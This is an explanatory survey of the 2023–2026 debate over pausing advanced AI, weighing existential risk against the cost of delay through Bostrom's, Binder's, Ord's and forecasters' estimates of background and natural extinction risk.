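# Is waiting nearly free? The cost of delay in the debate over pausing AI, 2023–2026

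## What a pause would delay and how its cost is counted

A pause, or moratorium, on advanced AI is a halt to the development of AI systems more capable than today's. Most people who want one fear that developers might lose control of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They regard this as an existential risk, meaning a chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, supporters and opponents of a pause have argued about how large that danger is and what humanity gives up by waiting.

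Estimates of the cost of waiting can differ by a factor of millions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A pause of five or fifty years is tiny compared with a future that might last billions of years. But 63 million people died in 2025, according to United Nations data presented in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023). If superintelligence could have saved most of them, a five-year pause might result in about 300 million preventable deaths.

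Proposed pauses vary considerably in length. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop for six months. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building it eventually. A public statement of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026).

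### Three kinds of loss

The cost of delay is what people lose by getting a technology later. For superintelligence, this cost includes the deaths and suffering it would have prevented, other benefits that arrive late, and longer exposure to background risk, meaning the existential risk that continues while new AI is paused.

The yearly death count is an upper limit on the lives lost to a one-year delay, because the loss includes only people who die during that year and whom the technology would have saved. It would save them only if the launch went well. If the launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from a year's delay is at most 80 percent of that year's deaths, or about 50 million lives at the 2025 count.

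People who live through the delay still lose something, because higher incomes, better services and new knowledge reach them later. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) simulated an AI company that devotes all its computing power to safety research for 7.5 months, then develops new models on its original schedule while continuing substantial safety work. Its customers lose about half the value of its services over two years but only 4.1 percent over five, because the company serves nobody during the safety phase and then catches up. The inputs come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages illustrate how the loss shrinks over time and do not predict its actual size. They do suggest that the measured loss from a pause depends heavily on how far ahead one looks.

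Background risk includes natural dangers such as asteroids and human-made ones such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens. It counts as a cost of delay only to the extent that superintelligence would reduce it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith thinks superintelligence could eventually do so, but would not be surprised if the first years after a safe launch were still dangerous. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) The risk could also change during a pause. Existing AI might spread the ability to make biological weapons, which would make waiting riskier, or it might help defend against them.

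### People alive now and people who might live

How much each loss matters depends on which side one takes in an ethical disagreement that predates the AI debate. On the person-affecting view, a choice is better or worse only because of its effects on people who exist. On the impersonal view, possible future lives also count, so extinction is bad mainly because it prevents them.

On the person-affecting view, a death from cancer during a pause and a death in an AI catastrophe are losses of the same kind, because each ends an existing person's life and takes away whatever that person would have gained from superintelligence. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh the deaths that occur during a pause directly against the danger of launching. Delayed benefits also count as a loss, since living people would have enjoyed them. Background existential risk adds only a little to the much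 larger chance of dying from ordinary causes.

On the impersonal view, the ranking of these harms nearly reverses. Sixty million deaths a year are still a terrible loss, but humanity survives them and still has a future. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would end that future. The main harm of a delay is therefore exposure to background risks like this one, while starting a better world later loses only a small part of a very long history.

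Bostrom considered both positions in 2003. If nobody now alive will live to benefit from very advanced technology, extinction would deprive existing people of an average of perhaps 40 years of life each. A person-affecting utilitarian would then treat extinction as very important but not overriding, in the same range as poverty and disease. If some living people have even a small chance of surviving to benefit, they have far more to lose, both from extinction and from dying of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should therefore balance speed against safety, whereas someone who counts all future lives should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

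Few people hold a purely person-affecting or purely impersonal view. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view as one perspective among several and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in this context "a morally glaring omission" and works out the cost of delay on both views.

### When waiting helps

Damon Binder proposed a very simple model of the timing problem in 2021. It compares the risk that builds up while humanity waits with the risk it takes at the moment of launch. The chance of coming through both is

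P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − r(t))

Here t is the number of years until launch, and h is the background risk per year, written as a fraction (0.001 for 0.1 percent). The term e^(−ht) is the chance of surviving t years at that rate, which is about 99 percent over ten years if h is 0.001. The launch risk r(t) is the probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if developers launch it at time t. It should fall as safety research advances.

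Waiting slightly longer has two effects. The launch becomes safer by however much r falls. Meanwhile a background disaster may strike first, with probability h per year, and it destroys a good outcome only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, which have probability 1 − r. Differentiating the formula gives the same comparison:

dP/dt = e^(−ht) × [−r′(t) − h(1 − r(t))]

where r′(t) is the yearly change in r, a negative number while safety improves. The chance of coming through rises with delay as long as r falls faster than h(1 − r) per year. With a launch risk of 20 percent and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, r must fall by more than 0.08 percentage points a year.

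The case for waiting therefore depends on how fast the danger shrinks. A 50 percent risk is a reason to wait if research is rapidly reducing it. If nobody can reduce it, and humanity will launch sooner or later, delay only prolongs exposure to the background risk. The model also treats every successful outcome as equally good and assumes that success ends the background risk.

The same formula works for one person's prospects if h becomes that person's yearly chance of dying. Carlsmith uses about 0.75 percent a year for individuals, from roughly 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, and 0.1 percent a year for existential risk from sources other than AI. By this reckoning, delay is worthwhile on either view if it lowers AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith expects safety research to easily achieve reductions of that size for some years, though maybe not for decades.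 Much of the case for a long pause depends on this judgment about research nobody has done yet.

How long waiting helps depends heavily on h. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks continuously at 10 percent a year. If h is 0.1 percent, waiting helps for about 30 years, until the launch risk is down to 1 percent. If h is 0.75 percent, waiting stops helping after about ten and a half years, when the risk is still near 7 percent. On these numbers, even the person-affecting view supports a decade's delay, but it does not support waiting until safety is nearly certain.

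Gan has since applied this condition, which Gan credits to Binder and Bostrom, to a pause partway through development. A month's pause adds safety knowledge, which lowers all later danger, but existing models remain dangerous during that month. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at nearly everything. At the start of that period, a month's pause removes about fifty times as much risk as it adds. The advantage shrinks as models grow more dangerous and less development remains to be made safer, and after about month 16 a pause does net harm. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause does net harm at any date. The calculation depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which Gan points out nobody has measured.

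### Where the 10 million years come from

Bostrom's 2003 figure is narrower than Binder's model and measures only how much of the future a delay uses up. Bostrom reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts one billion years and each year is worth about the same, starting it a year late loses a billionth of its value. Raising the chance that it happens at all by one percentage point gains a hundredth of its value, which is as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

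*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) offers a separate check based on the expansion of the universe, which puts some galaxies beyond humanity's reach each year. Ord estimates the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. At that rate, one percentage point would be worth some 50 million years of delay.

On either figure, the loss from delay is large in absolute terms and looks small only relative to what extinction would forfeit. By Bostrom's most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forfeits more than ten trillion potential human lives.

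The result also depends on several assumptions about value. Future lives must be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption. Their value must add up, so that a good life does not count for less because many others exist or because it comes later. Bostrom thought the broad conclusion could hold under some discounting of the future, but the figure of 10 million years does not hold under a constant yearly discount rate. At a rate of 1 percent, a gain of one percentage point in safety offsets about one year of delay.

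The calculation also depends on how long the future is. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) gives a range that starts at 200,000 more years, if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and runs to trillions. At the low end, one percentage point of risk is worth 2,000 years. Harris's *Summary* sets out a related objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. He argues that if existential risk is severe, reducing it matters less overwhelmingly than its advocates suppose, because a civilisation that keeps facing high risk, century after century, probably has a short future to protect.

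A late start may not shorten the future. *On the value of advancing progress* (Ord, 2024) shows that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings humanity's end closer. If humanity ends on a fixed date, a year's delay removes a year from the best part of history. But if it ends when technology reaches a certain stage, delay also postpones the end, and the loss may disappear.

Bostrom's figure counts only the lost time, and its largest omission is the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimate of total natural risk, about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. At that rate, humanity would have roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a wait of 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is best read as a measure of how much lost time a given gain in safety is worth.

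Dividing one percentage point by each yearly loss puts the competing claims on one scale:

| What a year of waiting puts at stake | Yearly loss | Delay that one percentage point less AI risk repays |
|---|---|---|
| One year of a billion-year future | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Humanity's survival, counting natural risk only | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
| Humanity's survival, counting all non-AI risk at Carlsmith's rate | 0.1 percent | 10 years |
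| The life of a person alive today, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.75 percent | 1 year and 4 months |

These delays apply if the launch risk is otherwise small; at a launch risk of 50 percent, each doubles. The drop from 10,000 years to 10 comes entirely from adding human-made dangers to natural ones, with no change of moral view.

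## The natural extinction rate and its use as a reason to wait

Nobody can directly measure how often natural disasters drive humans extinct, because it has never happened. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead estimates how high the yearly risk could be, given that humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. This estimate covers all natural hazards together, including undiscovered ones, which a sum of known hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would leave out. It assumes that the danger has not grown since prehistory.

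### How survival limits the risk

If the yearly risk of extinction is m and stays constant, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is

(1 − m)^200,000

If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10 percent chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been below one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is probably lower than 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000.

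Both numbers are upper limits on the risk. An annual risk of 1 in 10 million would give humanity a 98 percent chance of lasting this long, and a risk of 1 in a billion would give it nearly 100 percent, so our survival alone is barely evidence for one over the other. The 10 percent is the chance of surviving for 200,000 years if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000. It is easily mistaken for the chance that the risk is that high, but the two are equal only for someone who initially considered every possible rate equally plausible.

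A longer record of survival lowers the upper limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction. The 200,000-year figure comes from Ethiopian fossils, but a skull from Morocco may push the origin of modern humans back to 315,000 years ago, which would lower the limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 137,000. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. This figure may understate the risk to any one species, because several species of *Homo* died out while the genus survived. Still, the typical species in the human family lasted 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps, which also implies a yearly risk of roughly one in a million.

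Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 paper, meant his figure of 1 in 10,000 per century in *The Precipice* as a best guess. It covers the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction and draws on knowledge of particular hazards. For example, astronomers have probably found every asteroid more than 10 kilometres across that could threaten Earth, and none will hit it this century. In his 2024 essay on progress, Ord used a looser limit for extinction alone, below 1 in 1,000 per century.

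Expressed in the same units, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate of natural risk | Per year | Per century | Over a 50-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain ceiling, from 200,000 years of survival | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 280 |
| Probable ceiling, from 200,000 years of survival | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Ord's limit of 2024 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
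| Probable ceiling, from 2 million years of *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Ord's best guess in *The Precipice* | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Ord meant the estimates in *The Precipice* to show the right order of magnitude. The commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know even that much about existential risks. This doubt applies less to natural risk than to risks from new technology, because the survival record limits how much the estimate could understate natural risk.

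Other evidence is consistent with these ceilings. One of the higher estimates for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, gives a species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike roughly once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may occur every 17,000 years, which is close to the highest extinction rate consistent with human survival so far, but most of them probably do not threaten extinction. The worst eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeological evidence shows that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

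### Survivorship bias

Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can study its own survival. If science always took 195,000 years to develop, every species that developed it would find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its world. Only about the last 5,000 years of humanity's record would then be evidence about the extinction rate. Even a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to rule out, since a species facing that risk would have a 61 percent chance of surviving those 5,000 years.

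Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. They first used a model in which science depends on a single lucky step that is equally likely in any year, and found that the bias stays small. Even if the step takes billions of years on average, the near-certain ceiling only rises from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the probable ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

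The reason is that in a very dangerous world, the few species that reach science reach it early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science after a million, nearly every species would die out first, and the rare exceptions would develop science within about 1,000 years. Humans have a much longer history than those species would.

The bias becomes severe if early science is almost impossible, as it would be if it required many slow steps in sequence. To make a 200,000-year wait typical in a world with a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the researchers needed 16 such steps. Science then had less than a 0.02 percent chance of appearing within the first 100,000 years, an estimate they consider unrealistically confident. They note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread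 in Europe and western Asia.

Early art is only indirect evidence that science could have come early. The comparisons with other mammals and with ancient asteroid impacts are more reassuring, because events many millions of years ago had little effect on whether humans would later exist to study them. Survivorship bias could make the estimated upper limits on the natural extinction rate somewhat too low, but it probably does not invalidate them.

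### What past survival leaves out

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, makes a more damaging objection in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022). He gets a similarly low extinction rate from the same record, 1 in 600,000 a year, using 1/(3n), a standard formula for events that have not happened in n years. But he argues that this tells us little about how a modern, interdependent civilisation would cope with a natural disaster, because the harm depends on how vulnerable people are as well as on the hazard, and their vulnerability has changed enormously.

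Solar storms show the difference. A storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 occurs perhaps once every 100 to 500 years, so early humans lived through at least 400 of them and probably never noticed any harm. A similar storm today could disrupt power grids, pipelines and satellites, with damage that some studies put in the trillions of dollars. Researchers have not specifically studied whether a storm could bring down civilisation, and the harmless storms of prehistory do not help to answer that question.

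Disease also complicates the extinction estimate. In prehistory, a lethal pathogen might have killed one isolated group and left no archaeological trace. Today travellers could carry such a pathogen around the world, although modern medicine could also help contain it. Baum argues that a government could mistake a future asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, and counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space prompted some kind of military reaction. Of the hazards Baum surveys, only exploding stars seem unaffected by what humans do.

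Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had acknowledged part of this, noting that their ceilings apply only to risks that have stayed constant or declined. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction now, modern conditions would have to have made it between 14 and 870 times as dangerous, depending on the ceiling. The researchers would attribute most of that danger to human activity. But whether the risk is classed as natural or human-caused makes no difference to a decision about a pause, because people face all of it while they wait.

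Baum argues more broadly that extinction is not the only outcome that matters. According to the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A far smaller disaster could destroy a civilisation. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, and applying Baum's formula to that period gives something like an upper limit of 1 in 30,000 on the yearly chance of collapse. Applying it to two centuries of industrial society gives 1 in 600. The second figure is higher because a shorter track record can rule out less, not because there is evidence that collapse is likely. Baum does not estimate the total risk.

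How much a collapse matters depends partly on whether the survivors would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord have argued that the survivors very probably would, in which case most of humanity's future remains intact. Baum and colleagues were less optimistic in earlier work. Recovery matters much less on the person-affecting view, according to which a disaster that killed half the world's population would be about half as bad as extinction, even if civilisation later recovered completely.

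### How much longer a low risk would justify waiting

Leaving out human-made dangers lengthens the best pause by less than one might expect. In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks by 10 percent a year. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, Carlsmith's figure for all existential risk apart from AI, waiting helps for about 30 years. At Ord's natural rate of one in a million a year, it helps for about 99 years. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the near-certain upper limit on the natural rate, it helps for about 56 years.

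So a background risk 1,000 times lower makes the best wait only about three times longer, because later research has so little danger left to remove. A ten-year pause greatly reduces the overall risk at any of these rates, since it cuts the launch risk from 20 percent to about 7 percent, while even the highest of the three background rates adds only about a 1 percent chance of disaster. Whether one counts natural or total risk matters much more for pauses of a century or longer, and for shorter ones if safety research moves slowly.

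### Appeals to natural risk in the pause debate

Published arguments for a pause rarely seem to appeal to the natural extinction rate. Two works discuss it for other purposes. One of them, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites Ord's estimate of the natural rate but compares the danger from AI with the sum of all other existential risks, including human-made ones. Delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is high relative to that sum, and to increase it if the danger is relatively low.

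In the 2024 essay, Ord uses the low natural rate to answer the argument that faster progress in general might extend humanity's future by bringing forward technologies that protect it from natural threats. Ord replies that "there isn't actually much natural extinction risk for progress to reduce", whereas progress seems to be introducing larger risks. This weakens one reason to hurry, but it does not establish that waiting is safe, and Ord does not present it as an argument for pausing AI.

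The argument appears explicitly in online discussions among people worried about AI. In one, a participant objected to a 200-year pause on the grounds that other dangers add perhaps 1 to 3 percent existential risk every decade, which would accumulate to between 18 and 46 percent over the whole period. Someone else replied that a world capable of maintaining a pause for centuries could probably also prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Natural risks, which this person considered very low, would then be among the largest dangers left, along with authoritarian government and unforeseen threats. This reply distinguishes natural risk from total risk, but it depends on the assumption that international cooperation would first remove most of the human-made risk.

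Another commenter thought extinction from anything other than AI was extremely unlikely for decades, and favoured a global pause for at least that long. The same person thought lesser catastrophes were much more likely, including some that might set civilisation back by thousands of years. Baum's objection applies here because the low probability covers only extinction.

More often, advocates leave background risk out. Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, calls for a global stop to frontier AI development until there is a consensus that it is safe. Colbourn writes that opponents of a pause "either have long timelines or low p(doom)", where p(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. This leaves out anyone who expects superintelligence soon and considers it very dangerous, but opposes a long pause because they doubt that research will make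 it safer and worry about other disasters in the meantime.

For people who are very pessimistic about AI, the omission may matter little at first. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that rushing to build superintelligence would destroy the benefits people hope to gain from it. If they are right, a disaster during a pause would prevent few good outcomes. With a launch risk of 95 percent and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as research reduces the launch risk by more than 0.005 percentage points a year. Background risk matters more as the launch gets safer, so it mainly affects when to end a pause.

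Some arguments for very long delays rely only on the length of the future. The best-known source for this reasoning is Bostrom's figure of 10 million years. People in online debates have applied the same reasoning to AI, suggesting that a 1,000-year delay would be worth it for a one-percentage-point gain in safety. On the impersonal view, they would be right if natural risk were the only danger. But at Carlsmith's rate for all non-AI risk, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving the wait.

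### The long reflection

The idea closest to a very long pause is the "long reflection", which Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed. During this period, humanity would work out what is valuable before making ambitious and possibly irreversible decisions about its future. According to the encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*, Ord suggested it last centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million years.

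These periods make sense only because, in Ord's plan, humanity reaches "existential security" before the reflection begins, meaning it has drastically reduced existential risk and can keep it low. Even natural risk would have to fall before humanity could safely spend a million years thinking, since at Ord's current estimate of that risk, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving that long. At a total risk of 0.1 percent a year, 300 years of reflection would carry about a 26 percent chance of catastrophe.

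Opponents of an indefinite AI pause have nevertheless treated the long reflection as an early proposal for one, citing MacAskill's million years alongside Bostrom's 10 million. This reading has some basis, since building superintelligence could be the kind of irreversible project that people should think about first. But Ord's plan was to reduce existential risk before starting the long reflection, and a long wait now would begin while that risk was still high. Supporters of such a wait would need a separate argument that humanity could reduce its other risks without superintelligence.

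Critics have also questioned whether the two stages can be separated. According to the entry, Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson have objected that humanity could not reduce existential risk to near zero without making large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global government, space settlement and cognitive enhancement. The reflection is supposed to inform those same decisions. The same problem arises with AI if humanity needs superintelligence to become secure.

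In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant worries that the reflection would never end and would prefer an unrestricted future of computer-emulated human minds. Other supporters of reflection do not want to postpone superintelligence for it. The 2025 essay *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do*, for example, proposes delaying space settlement while superintelligent AI philosophers spend a long time studying ethics.

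## Dangers other than new AI that continue during a pause

Nuclear weapons, biological research and climate change would still pose risks during a pause in AI development, so natural hazards are only a small part of the background risk. Someone who argues that waiting is nearly free because nature rarely wipes out a species is counting only that small part. Humanity's long survival provides little evidence about the other risks, since people have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years and the tools to redesign viruses for less time. Estimates of total background risk therefore depend on judgment and can differ by a factor of 80.

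### Ord's estimates without AI

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each major danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the century to 2120. The researcher Michael Aird (2020) lists the figures in a public database of such estimates. Without AI, they are:

| Cause | Chance per century | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
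| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Sum | about 1 in 11 | 9.0 |

The sum is slightly too high, because it double-counts cases in which two catastrophes would both have happened. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one is 8.7 percent. Spread evenly over 100 years, the yearly rate is

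1 − (1 − 0.087)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100, close to Carlsmith's 0.1 percent. Ord's natural rate is one in a million a year, so using it for the total understates the danger of waiting by a factor of about 900. Using the probable natural ceiling of 1 in 87,000 understates it by a factor of about 80.

The first three rows account for 96 percent of the total. Nuclear war contributes little because Ord gave a full-scale war a 5 percent chance of happening this century and, if it happened, only a 2 percent chance of ending humanity's potential. The "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments, microbes brought back from other planets, and aliens. Much of the background risk thus comes from technologies that do not exist yet. They may be more dangerous late in the century, in which case the first decade of a pause would be safer than average.

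*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports Ord's warning that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If all of them were off by that much in the same direction, the yearly rate could be as low as about 0.03 percent or as high as about 0.3 percent. Aird's database includes a far lower estimate by James Fodor, who puts extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 percent per century. That is more than 10,000 times below Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from the same cause. A 2008 survey of conference participants gave a median of 2 percent by 2100, which is much closer to Ord's figure. Aird cautions that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

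In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading below the worst projections and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine, the prospect of a new arms race and a collapse in funding for arms-control work. On pandemics he saw both progress and setbacks. Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, but governments spent little on preparing for the next outbreak, and language models were making it easier to learn how to engineer pathogens.

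Ord did not give new percentages for these changes. By his 2020 figures, tripling the nuclear risk would raise the century's total risk from dangers other than AI only from 9.0 to 9.2 percent, while a one-third increase in the risk from engineered pandemics would add more than a full percentage point.

### The forecasting tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave much lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could earn money by persuading others.

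Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the results with Ord's. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074 percent from nuclear war, 0.01 percent from engineered pathogens, 0.0018 percent from natural pathogens and 0.0043 percent from non-human causes. These add up to 0.09 percent over 78 years, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. That happens to match the probable ceiling on natural risk, so on these figures the ceiling would also be an accurate estimate of total background risk.

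Superforecasters may also have had other dangers in mind. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction from any cause, their median was 1 percent. Subtracting their 0.38 percent for AI leaves 0.62 percent, which is seven times the sum of the other named causes and comes to about 1 in 13,000 a year. Some of the gap may be a statistical artefact, since the medians of separate questions need not add up. Experts were more pessimistic, with a median of 6 percent for extinction from any cause, according to the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Subtracting the AI experts' 3 percent for AI leaves roughly 1 in 2,600 a year.

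The tournament's estimates differ from Ord's partly because the definitions differ. The tournament counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people remained, while Ord included any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Superforecasters thought lesser disasters much more likely. They gave a 9 percent chance that, at some point before 2100, a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, including about 2 percent for AI. The other 7 percent is roughly 0.09 percent a year, the same as Ord's rate for existential catastrophe. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many such disasters humanity could recover from.

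Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about how the dangers compare. They rank AI, nuclear and natural risk in the same order. Hadshar and the institute write that the ratios match too, but Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters rate it about five times as dangerous. Ord also considers engineered pandemics far more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war far more dangerous.

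It is hard to say whether the experts' or the superforecasters' numbers deserve more trust. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Answers can also depend heavily on how a question is put. In a separate survey, members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when they had to state odds instead of percentages. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either group towards the other.

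By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across all the scored questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear connection with views on long-term risk. The results so far give no reason to prefer either group's background rate.

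### A ten-year wait worked through

In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Denkenberger (2025) replied to Michael Dickens, who had written that building AI might raise or lower other risks. Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, supposed that AI carries a 10 percent existential risk if developed now and that all other causes add a background risk of 0.1 percent a year. A ten-year delay would then add about 1 percentage point of background risk, so it would make sense if it brought AI risk below 9 percent.

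The timing formula gives a slightly higher threshold. Launching now succeeds with probability 0.90, so waiting ten years until AI risk has fallen to r is better if

0.999^10 × (1 − r) > 0.90

which means r must be below 9.1 percent. Denkenberger's rounder figure subtracts the full 1 percent of background risk, including cases in which the AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

With a natural rate of 1 in 87,000 a year in place of 0.1 percent, the threshold rises from 9.1 to 9.99 percent. The choice of rate therefore changes the decision only if ten years of research leaves AI risk between those two figures. If research halves the risk to 5 percent, the combined risk of waiting and then launching is 5.9 percent at the full background rate and 5.0 percent at the natural rate, both far below the 10 percent risk of launching now. If research achieves nothing, waiting increases the combined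 risk by 0.9 percentage points at the full rate and by only 0.01 at the natural rate.

Longer waits leave much more room for error. The table shows how far AI risk must fall from 10 percent to repay a wait of ten or fifty years:

| Background estimate | Risk per year | Ten-year wait | Fifty-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable natural ceiling, or superforecasters' named causes | 1 in 87,000 | 9.99% | 9.95% |
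| Superforecasters' total without AI | 1 in 13,000 | 9.93% | 9.6% |
| Experts' total without AI | 1 in 2,600 | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| Ord's causes without AI | 1 in 1,100 | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Denkenberger's example | 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 5.4% |

Over a ten-year pause, a safety improvement of less than one percentage point would offset these other dangers, even at the highest of these rates. Over fifty years, research would have to remove almost half the danger from new AI to offset them at Denkenberger's rate, but almost none of it at the natural rate.

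### How a pause could change the other risks

The calculation so far assumes background risk stays constant, but existing AI could change it during a pause. Nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, and users would keep finding new uses for them.

Biological weapons are the most closely studied case. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which considers only attacks by a lone individual, estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if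 AI helped many more science graduates both make viruses and plan attacks.

In mid-2025 Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill, the chance of an outbreak would only double. Practical obstacles seem to offset much of the help that a model gives.

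An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from extinction, and nobody has shown that the risk of the worst pandemics would rise in the same proportion. If it did, a fivefold increase in Ord's figure for engineered pandemics would add about 0.14 percentage points a year to background risk. In Denkenberger's example, the threshold for a ten-year wait would drop from 9.1 to 7.9 percent. Existing models can create similar problems in computer security. Attackers and defenders would both keep their tools during a pause, but defenders would gain time to repair weaknesses before more capable models arrived.

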